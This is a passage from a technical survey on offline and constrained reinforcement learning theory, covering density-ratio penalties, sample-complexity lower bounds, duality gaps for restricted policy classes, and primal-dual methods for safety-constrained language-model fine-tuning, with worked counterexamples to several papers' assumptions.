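The penalty also increases the amount of data needed. With curvature α, a sampling error of order n^(−1/2) in the objective becomes an error of order n^(−1/4)/√α in the ratio. Since α must shrink in proportion to the target error ε, this gives the ε⁻⁶ requirement mentioned earlier. With a quadratic penalty, the bound also grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ), so doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by 64.

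The first version of the theorem requires the data to cover both the optimal policy and the penalised one. Capping the ratio at a chosen bound removes the need to cover the penalised policy. If the data do not cover the optimal policy, the capped method competes with the best policy whose ratio stays below the cap.

Zhan and colleagues also prove an ε⁻² guarantee without a penalty, for classes that contain the original w* and V*. This guarantee requires the data to cover every state that any policy might visit. The optimal policy must also visit each state at least a fixed fraction as often as that state appears in the data. Their counterexample violates this condition, and many practical datasets would too.

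### Penalising violations of the flow

In *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trace the failures to ratios that do not correspond to a real occupancy. They prove that the unpenalised method can fail even in a bandit problem, where the agent makes a single choice.

Suppose one option pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, another always pays 0, and the data contain both equally often. The optimal value is ½, and the correct ratio is 2 for the first option and 0 for the second. Also suppose the ratio class contains a candidate that assigns 0 to the first option and 0.002 to the second. This candidate averages 0.001 over the data, whereas a real ratio averages 1.

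With V fixed at ½, the correct ratio has a true payoff of 0.5 and the invalid one 0.4995. With 10,000 observations, the payoff of the correct ratio varies by about 0.007 from sample to sample, so the invalid ratio has the higher payoff in almost half of samples. When this happens, the learner normalises the weights and always chooses the option with zero reward.

An augmented Lagrangian fixes this by adding a quadratic penalty for violating the constraints. In this bandit, the penalty would be proportional to (E[w] − 1)², which is about 1 for the invalid ratio and typically about 0.0001 for the correct one. The penalty vanishes at the true solution, unlike a penalty on w itself, so it adds no bias and does not have to shrink as the target error gets smaller. Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain an error of order 1/√n, and hence an ε⁻² guarantee, with data that cover only the optimal policy.

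They also show that a better analysis cannot always establish a 1/√n rate for the penalty on the ratio. The penalty achieves this rate in simple bandits, but when the best action depends on an observed context, it converges more slowly on some problems, whatever its strength. A weak penalty fails to keep the ratios valid in important states, and a strong one introduces too much bias.

In problems with many steps, the squared violation is hard to estimate from recorded data. Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore rewrite it as an optimisation over additional functions, much as a square becomes a maximum in the demand-curve problem. Their algorithm, CORAL, has two versions, only one of which learns a model of the environment. Both assume that the data's action probabilities are known.

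Ko and colleagues point out that CORAL and PRO-RL need only single-policy realizability, but require solving minimax problems that may have no efficient solution routine. They also describe POCC, a later method for constrained problems that can be solved efficiently and has partial-coverage guarantees. POCC needs an auxiliary class that contains a suitable function for every candidate ratio, a requirement that resembles closedness.

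### Two value functions and a trillion states

All these methods assume something about density ratios. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability of the optimal value function and good coverage are not enough on their own. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove this and more. For every S ≥ 9 and every γ between ½ and 1, they construct a family of environments with at most S states and two actions, a class of just two value functions, and a data distribution, with these properties:

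- In every environment of the family, the class contains the value function of every policy.
- The coverage ratio C is at most 16 for every policy.
- Any algorithm with fewer than c·S^(1/3) observations has an expected loss of at least c′/(1 − γ) in some environment of the family, where c and c′ are fixed positive constants.

For a trillion states, S^(1/3) is 10,000. In a continuous state space, S has no upper limit, so no finite amount of data is enough for all such problems. The theorem concerns the information in the data, so faster computers would not help.

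In the construction, the first action at the start leads to a known reward. The second leads to an intermediate state drawn at random from a hidden subset, and from there to a final state where the agent stays. The environments are of two types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden subset | ½ | ¼ |
| Chance of reaching X (reward 1) from inside the subset | ¼ | ½ |
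| Chance of reaching Z from outside the subset | ¾ | ½ |
| Reward in Z | ⅓ | 1 |

In all other cases, the agent reaches a final state with zero reward. After discounting, the first action is equivalent to an average final reward of ⅜. It is therefore better than the second action in type 1, where the second yields ¼, and worse in type 2, where the second yields ½.

Within each type, all intermediate states have the same value, because the lower reward in Z offsets the higher chance of reaching it, or both are equal. The value functions therefore do not depend on the hidden subset, and two functions suffice for the whole family.

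The data contain intermediate states from inside and outside the subset, but never the reward in Z. In both types, ⅛ of the recorded transitions from intermediate states lead to X, ⅜ lead to Z and ½ lead to the state without reward. The learner can begin to tell the types apart only when an intermediate state appears more than once. For example, two visits to the same randomly chosen state both lead to X with probability 1/32 in type 1 and 1/16 in type 2. Repeats are rare until the dataset has about √S observations, which is somewhat more than the S^(1/3) in the theorem.

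No policy can reach the intermediate states outside the subset, so in this sense the data cover too much. A second theorem by Foster and colleagues rules out such unreachable states by requiring the data to come from a mixture of real policies. For any coverage bound C of at least 64, the number of observations needed is then at least of order

min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }.

It therefore grows either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in the coverage bound or the effective horizon.

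Foster and colleagues note that realizability and coverage are enough when transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, they are enough if the learner can also restart a simulator from states in the data and the class contains the value function of every policy. Bellman completeness would also help, but here it would require an enormous class. In a type 2 environment, applying the Bellman backup to the type 1 value function gives different values inside and outside the hidden subset, so the class would need a separate function for each possible subset.

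Ko and colleagues' condition on value functions holds throughout this family, so their guarantee must depend on the ratio class. In type 2, the optimal policy takes the second action, and its ratio is positive only on the intermediate states in the hidden subset. If a class contains the correct ratio for every possible subset, the logarithm of its size is about 0.56 times the number of intermediate states. The ε⁻² guarantee then requires an amount of data proportional to the number of states. A small ratio class avoids this requirement only if its designer already knows a great deal about which states the optimal policy visits.

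## Constraints, multipliers and the cost of a restricted policy class

A developer may want a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm of its answers below a limit. The primal player then chooses a policy π, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and the dual player sets a price on harm. If R(π) is the policy's average reward, C(π) its average cost and κ the limit, the objective is

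L(π,λ) = R(π) − λ·(C(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0.

Here the primal player maximises and the dual player minimises, the reverse of the usual roles. As in the problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, the dual player's best reply rules out any policy that breaks the constraint. The objective for any other policy is its reward R(π).

With several constraints, the dual player chooses one multiplier for each. These few numbers can be represented without a network, so the dual class can contain every value that matters, and any gap must come from restricting the policies. The choice of dual class matters again when every input has its own constraint. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an image encoder to resist adversarial noise while keeping its output on each clean image close to the original. It trains a second network to supply a multiplier for each image, which works much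 better than using a single multiplier for all images.

### Why the gap closes over all policies

When an episode involves several decisions, the return is not concave in the policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it chooses "go" in two successive states, and choosing "stop" in either state ends the episode with a return of 0. If it goes with probability p in the first state and q in the second, its return is pq. Always going earns 1 and always stopping earns 0, but the policy that averages their action probabilities earns ½·½ = ¼, less than the average of their returns, ½.

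Another policy, which goes half the time in the first state and always in the second, does earn ½. It comes from averaging the two policies' occupancy measures instead of their action probabilities. The policy that always stops never reaches the second state, so the averaged policy acts there as the other policy does. The average of any two occupancy measures satisfies the flow equation and is therefore the occupancy measure of some policy. Since rewards and costs are linear in the occupancy measure, that policy has exactly the average reward and cost.

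Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, build their proof on this fact. Let P(t) be the best reward once the developer has lowered the cost limit by t. If one policy is best for t₁ and another for t₂, the policy with the average occupancy meets the average limit and earns the average reward, so P is concave. Some straight line therefore touches P at t = 0 and lies nowhere below it. Call its slope −λ*. Any policy π meets a limit lowered by t = κ − C(π), so

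R(π) ≤ P(κ − C(π)) ≤ P(0) − λ*·(κ − C(π)).

Rearranging this gives L(π,λ*) ≤ P(0) for every π. By choosing λ*, the dual player can therefore keep the Lagrangian from exceeding P(0), the best feasible reward, so the duality gap is zero.

The line could be vertical if every feasible policy met the limit with no slack. Slater's condition excludes this by requiring that some policy satisfy every constraint with slack. It also bounds the multiplier, as the margin φ did for Ko and colleagues. If a policy π̄ stays m below the limit, λ* is at most (P(0) − R(π̄))/m.

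The theorem covers the class of all randomised policies, and it shows that two values are equal without producing a policy. These limits qualify the natural inference in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that constrained learning seems no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the search for multipliers.

### Two policies and no coin

Suppose the class contains only two policies. A has reward 1 and cost 1, B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.5. Only B is feasible, so the best feasible reward is 0. The payoffs against a multiplier λ are

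L(A,λ) = 1 − λ/2 and L(B,λ) = λ/2.

The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.5. The dual value and the gap are therefore both 0.5.

B stays 0.5 below the limit, so Slater's condition holds. But P, the best reward as a function of the limit, is not concave, because it is 0 for every limit below 1 and then jumps to 1. The dual player can only use straight lines that lie on or above both policies, and the lowest of these has height ½ at a limit of 0.5. Slater's condition guarantees a zero gap only when P is concave, and a non-convex policy class does not ensure that it is.

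Choosing between A and B by a fair coin toss gives reward ½ and cost ½, which closes the gap, as mixtures of generators did earlier. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the learner choose a distribution over policies. Its equilibrium theorem applies to the average of the distributions from all rounds, not to the final policy.

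### What an imperfect copy of a policy costs

A network is usually far more flexible than a class of two policies. Paternain and colleagues call a class ε-universal if, for every policy, it contains one whose action probabilities in each state differ from that policy's by at most ε in total.

Small differences add up over time. Each new choice adds at most ε to the difference between the two policies' distributions over states and actions, and the environment's own transitions cannot increase it. By step t it is at most (t + 1)ε. The discounted average over all steps is

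(1 − γ)·Σ γᵗ·(t + 1)·ε = ε/(1 − γ),

which is the bound that Paternain and colleagues prove for the occupancy measures. If rewards and costs are at most B in size, replacing a policy by its copy changes the average reward or cost per step by at most δ = Bε/(1 − γ).

Now lower the cost limit by δ and take the best policy for this stricter limit. Its copy in the class costs at most δ more, so it still meets the original limit, and it earns at most δ less. The stricter limit itself reduces the reward by at most λ_δ·δ, where λ_δ is the multiplier of the stricter problem, which must also satisfy Slater's condition. Hence

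P* − (1 + λ_δ)·δ ≤ best feasible reward in the class ≤ dual value of the class ≤ P*,

where P* is the best feasible reward over all policies. With several constraints, λ_δ is the sum of the multipliers. The class loses little reward, and its own duality gap is no larger than (1 + λ_δ)·δ, so it contains an approximate saddle point.

With γ = 0.99, B = 1 and λ_δ = 4, the loss can be as large as 500ε, so the copy's error ε must be below 0.00002 to guarantee a loss below 0.01.

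*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to constraints on risk, such as the average of the worst few percent of rewards. It also assumes that the restricted class contains a feasible policy, and it states the loss as being of order ε/(1 − γ). That order is correct for rewards per step, but both papers use total discounted rewards, for which the loss can be larger by another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards. If every policy in the class errs with probability at least 0.0005 per step, ε is 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the best total falls from 100 to about 95.3, while ε/(1 − γ) is only 0.1.

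Universality is also a stronger premise than it looks. If a policy turns left below some threshold and right above it, a network whose probabilities vary continuously with the state must be badly wrong somewhere near the threshold, so ε is at least 1. However, the derivation above needs to approximate only one policy, the best one under the stricter limit, and an error in a state matters only in proportion to how often that policy visits it. Approximate realizability of that policy is therefore enough.

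### Constraints on a predictor

In supervised learning, the constraint might limit a classifier's error on one group of people. The duality gap over all functions can then be zero even if the losses are not convex. When the inputs vary continuously, a single function can follow one rule on half of the inputs and another on the rest, so it can match a mixture of the two rules without randomizing.

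*Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) proves a bound of the same form as the one for policies. The learner minimises here, so the restricted class can only raise the dual value D:

P* ≤ D ≤ P* + (1 + sum of the multipliers)·Mν,

where ν is the error in representing functions and M limits how fast the losses change with the prediction. The multipliers again belong to a slightly stricter problem. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) measures the representation error as an average over the data. This is much milder than a bound in every state, and a continuous network can come close to a step function in this sense.

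*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain et al., 2021) extends the theory to non-convex losses and gives a reason not to impose the constraints directly on the sample. In its example, the learner has two candidates, with true losses of 1/16 and 1/8. Both satisfy the two true constraints, but the better one meets both with equality. The same random fluctuation pushes its two measured constraint values in opposite directions, so one of them exceeds its limit with probability one. The learner therefore picks the worse candidate, however large the sample. Slater's condition fails here because both candidates meet one of the constraints with equality.

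Chamon and colleagues instead search for multipliers on the sample and minimise the resulting Lagrangian. Their bound on the value adds a sampling term to the representation term. For feasibility, they show only that some minimiser of the Lagrangian is feasible at the best multipliers, but others may not be.

### Language models with a closed-form solution

Developers usually also penalise a language model for moving away from a reference model π₀. The penalty is η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the answer probabilities have changed. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy among all distributions over answers then has a closed form:

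π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp( (r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y))/η ) / Z_λ(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone,

g(λ) = η·E[log Z_λ(x)] + λκ,

which is convex. The contest between a network and a multiplier has become a search for the lowest point of a curve.

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) analyse this approach when one group's preferences define the reward and a second, protected group must receive a minimum average welfare. They learn both rewards from recorded comparisons between pairs of answers. The set of all answer distributions is convex and the penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so under Slater's condition the duality gap is zero and the optimal policy is unique.

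Slater's condition can also be checked from data by finding the highest estimated welfare that any answer to each prompt gives the protected group, then averaging over prompts. If this average exceeds the required minimum by more than the estimation error, the condition holds.

Latham and Moharrami acknowledge the closed form's limitations. Computing Z_λ(x) requires summing over all possible answers, which is practical for a short list of candidates but not for free text. The reward must be linear in known features; otherwise the resulting error may persist no matter how many comparisons people supply. The constraint applies to the average over prompts, so the policy can still give a very harmful answer to a particular prompt.

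Adding a constant to the welfare of every answer to one prompt changes the average welfare but leaves all comparisons between those answers unchanged. A developer who has only comparisons therefore cannot fix the scale on which to set the minimum average welfare. Requiring an improvement over the reference model instead avoids this ambiguity, although it is a different constraint.

### A saddle point among the parameters

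Most developers train the network's weights directly. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so ordinary descent-ascent can circle, as it does in the game xy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses an optimistic method, which takes each step with a prediction of the next gradient. The simplest prediction is twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

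When the primal player can choose any distribution over answers, the final policy and multiplier provably converge exponentially fast to the saddle point. For one constraint, rewards between −1 and 1, and a KL penalty of strength 0.05, the bound shrinks by a factor of ten about every 140 rounds.

The paper then extends the result to policies π_θ computed from weights θ. It asserts that a saddle point exists in this class because some π_θ satisfies Slater's condition. It also assumes that the set of weights is closed and convex, rewards are bounded, every answer has probability at least p_min, and the log-probabilities change at a bounded rate with the weights. None of these assumptions makes the set of policies convex. A lemma in the convergence proof likewise assumes that the set of weights is convex but then uses convexity of the set of policies.

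A network with a single weight shows that the premises are not enough. Let θ lie between −5 and 5, and let the network give three possible answers to one prompt probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1:

| Answer | Weight in the network | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | exp(θ) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | exp(−θ) | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The cost limit is 0.5, the reference model chooses each answer a third of the time, and the KL penalty has strength 0.05. At θ = −5 the cost is 0.007, well below the limit, so Slater's condition holds. The other premises hold too. The network is feasible only if it chooses the second answer at least half the time, which requires θ to be at most −0.48. The best feasible value of the penalised reward is about 0.19. The dual value is about 0.44, reached at λ = 1, where θ = −5 and θ = 5 are equally good. The restricted game therefore has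 a duality gap of about 0.25 and no saddle point. Yet the paper's error term is zero with exact updates, so its corollary would imply convergence to a saddle point.

Three other premises would help. The first is that the class of policies is itself convex, as when every pair of prompt and answer has its own unrestricted weight. Li and colleagues show that their updates of the weights and of the distributions then produce the same policies. The class in their small worked example is also convex, because with only two answers and one weight the possible policies form an interval.

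Alternatively, the class may contain the closed-form solution at the optimal multiplier. Under this condition, called saddle-point realizability, the original saddle point is still a saddle point of the restricted problem, without any convexity assumption. The one-weight network does not meet this condition. The unrestricted solution chooses the first two answers about equally often and the third almost never, but the network gives the first two equal probability only at θ = 0, where the third has probability ⅓.

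If a near-optimal policy satisfies a slightly stricter limit and the class contains only a close approximation of it, the gap is still small by the earlier bound. An approximate saddle point then exists, though an exact one may not.

Even where a saddle point exists, the corollary guarantees little for long answers, because its error term includes the error of each update divided by the square of p_min. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, p_min is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic training run.

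The experiment is more favourable to the method. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts, with step sizes chosen to destabilise ordinary training. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary one on both helpfulness and safety, as judged by learned scoring models. They applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and trained the policy with PPO, a standard method that limits the size of each policy update. The result supports using the correction to steady the multiplier, but the experiment does not test whether the network's policies contain a saddle point.

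### From the right multiplier to a feasible model

At λ = 1 in the two-policy example, A, B and every mixture of them have the same payoff. Only the equal mixture solves the constrained problem, but a learner that is given the correct multiplier and maximises the Lagrangian perfectly may still return A, whose cost is twice the limit, or B, which earns no reward.

Averaging over training hides the problem. If the model alternates between A and B, its average cost is exactly 0.5, even though half of the saved models violate the limit. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to guarantees for such mixtures because a user would have to store all the policies and draw one at random, and the policy drawn might violate the constraints badly.

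A KL or entropy penalty makes the best policy unique for each multiplier. Suppose A and B are two possible answers to one prompt and the reference model chooses each half the time. With a penalty of strength η, the best policy chooses A with probability

1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/η)).

The probability of A is ½ at λ = 1, but a weak penalty makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. At λ = 0.99, the probability is 0.55 for η = 0.05 but more than 0.9999 for η = 0.001.

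Even with an exact multiplier, the policy itself can be inaccurate. With λ = 1 and η = 0.05, a model that chooses A 60% of the time has a payoff only 0.001 below the maximum, but its cost is 0.6. In general, if costs lie between 0 and 1, a policy within ξ of the best payoff can have an average cost up to √(ξ/(2η)) higher than the best policy's. A network may fall short by ξ because training stopped early or because its class does not contain the closed-form policy.

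Lu and colleagues prove a related result for problems with many steps. They add an entropy bonus of strength τ, search for the multipliers, and then solve the problem again with those multipliers fixed to get a single policy. If the multipliers' dual value is within Δ of the optimum, the policy's constraint violation is of order √(Δ/τ). Its loss of reward is of the same order, plus a bias of order τ. To reduce both to a target error ε, τ must shrink in proportion to ε and Δ in proportion to ε³.

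Lu and colleagues' faster algorithm updates the policy once for each update of the multipliers, after solving the first problem more thoroughly. When the learner can set every action probability separately, it needs a number of steps of order ε^(−3.5), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many steps. The same rate holds for policies built from fixed features if the features represent the values of actions to within an error of order ε⁴. The earlier results they list for such policies require errors of order ε⁸ or ε¹⁶. For a target error of 0.1, ignoring constants, these limits are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶.

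A developer can also train with a stricter limit than the true one. In the example with η = 0.05, lowering the cost limit from 0.5 to 0.4 makes the best policy choose A 40% of the time. A model whose payoff is within 0.001 of the maximum then chooses A at most about half the time, so it meets the original limit. This margin lowers the intended reward from 0.5 to 0.4.
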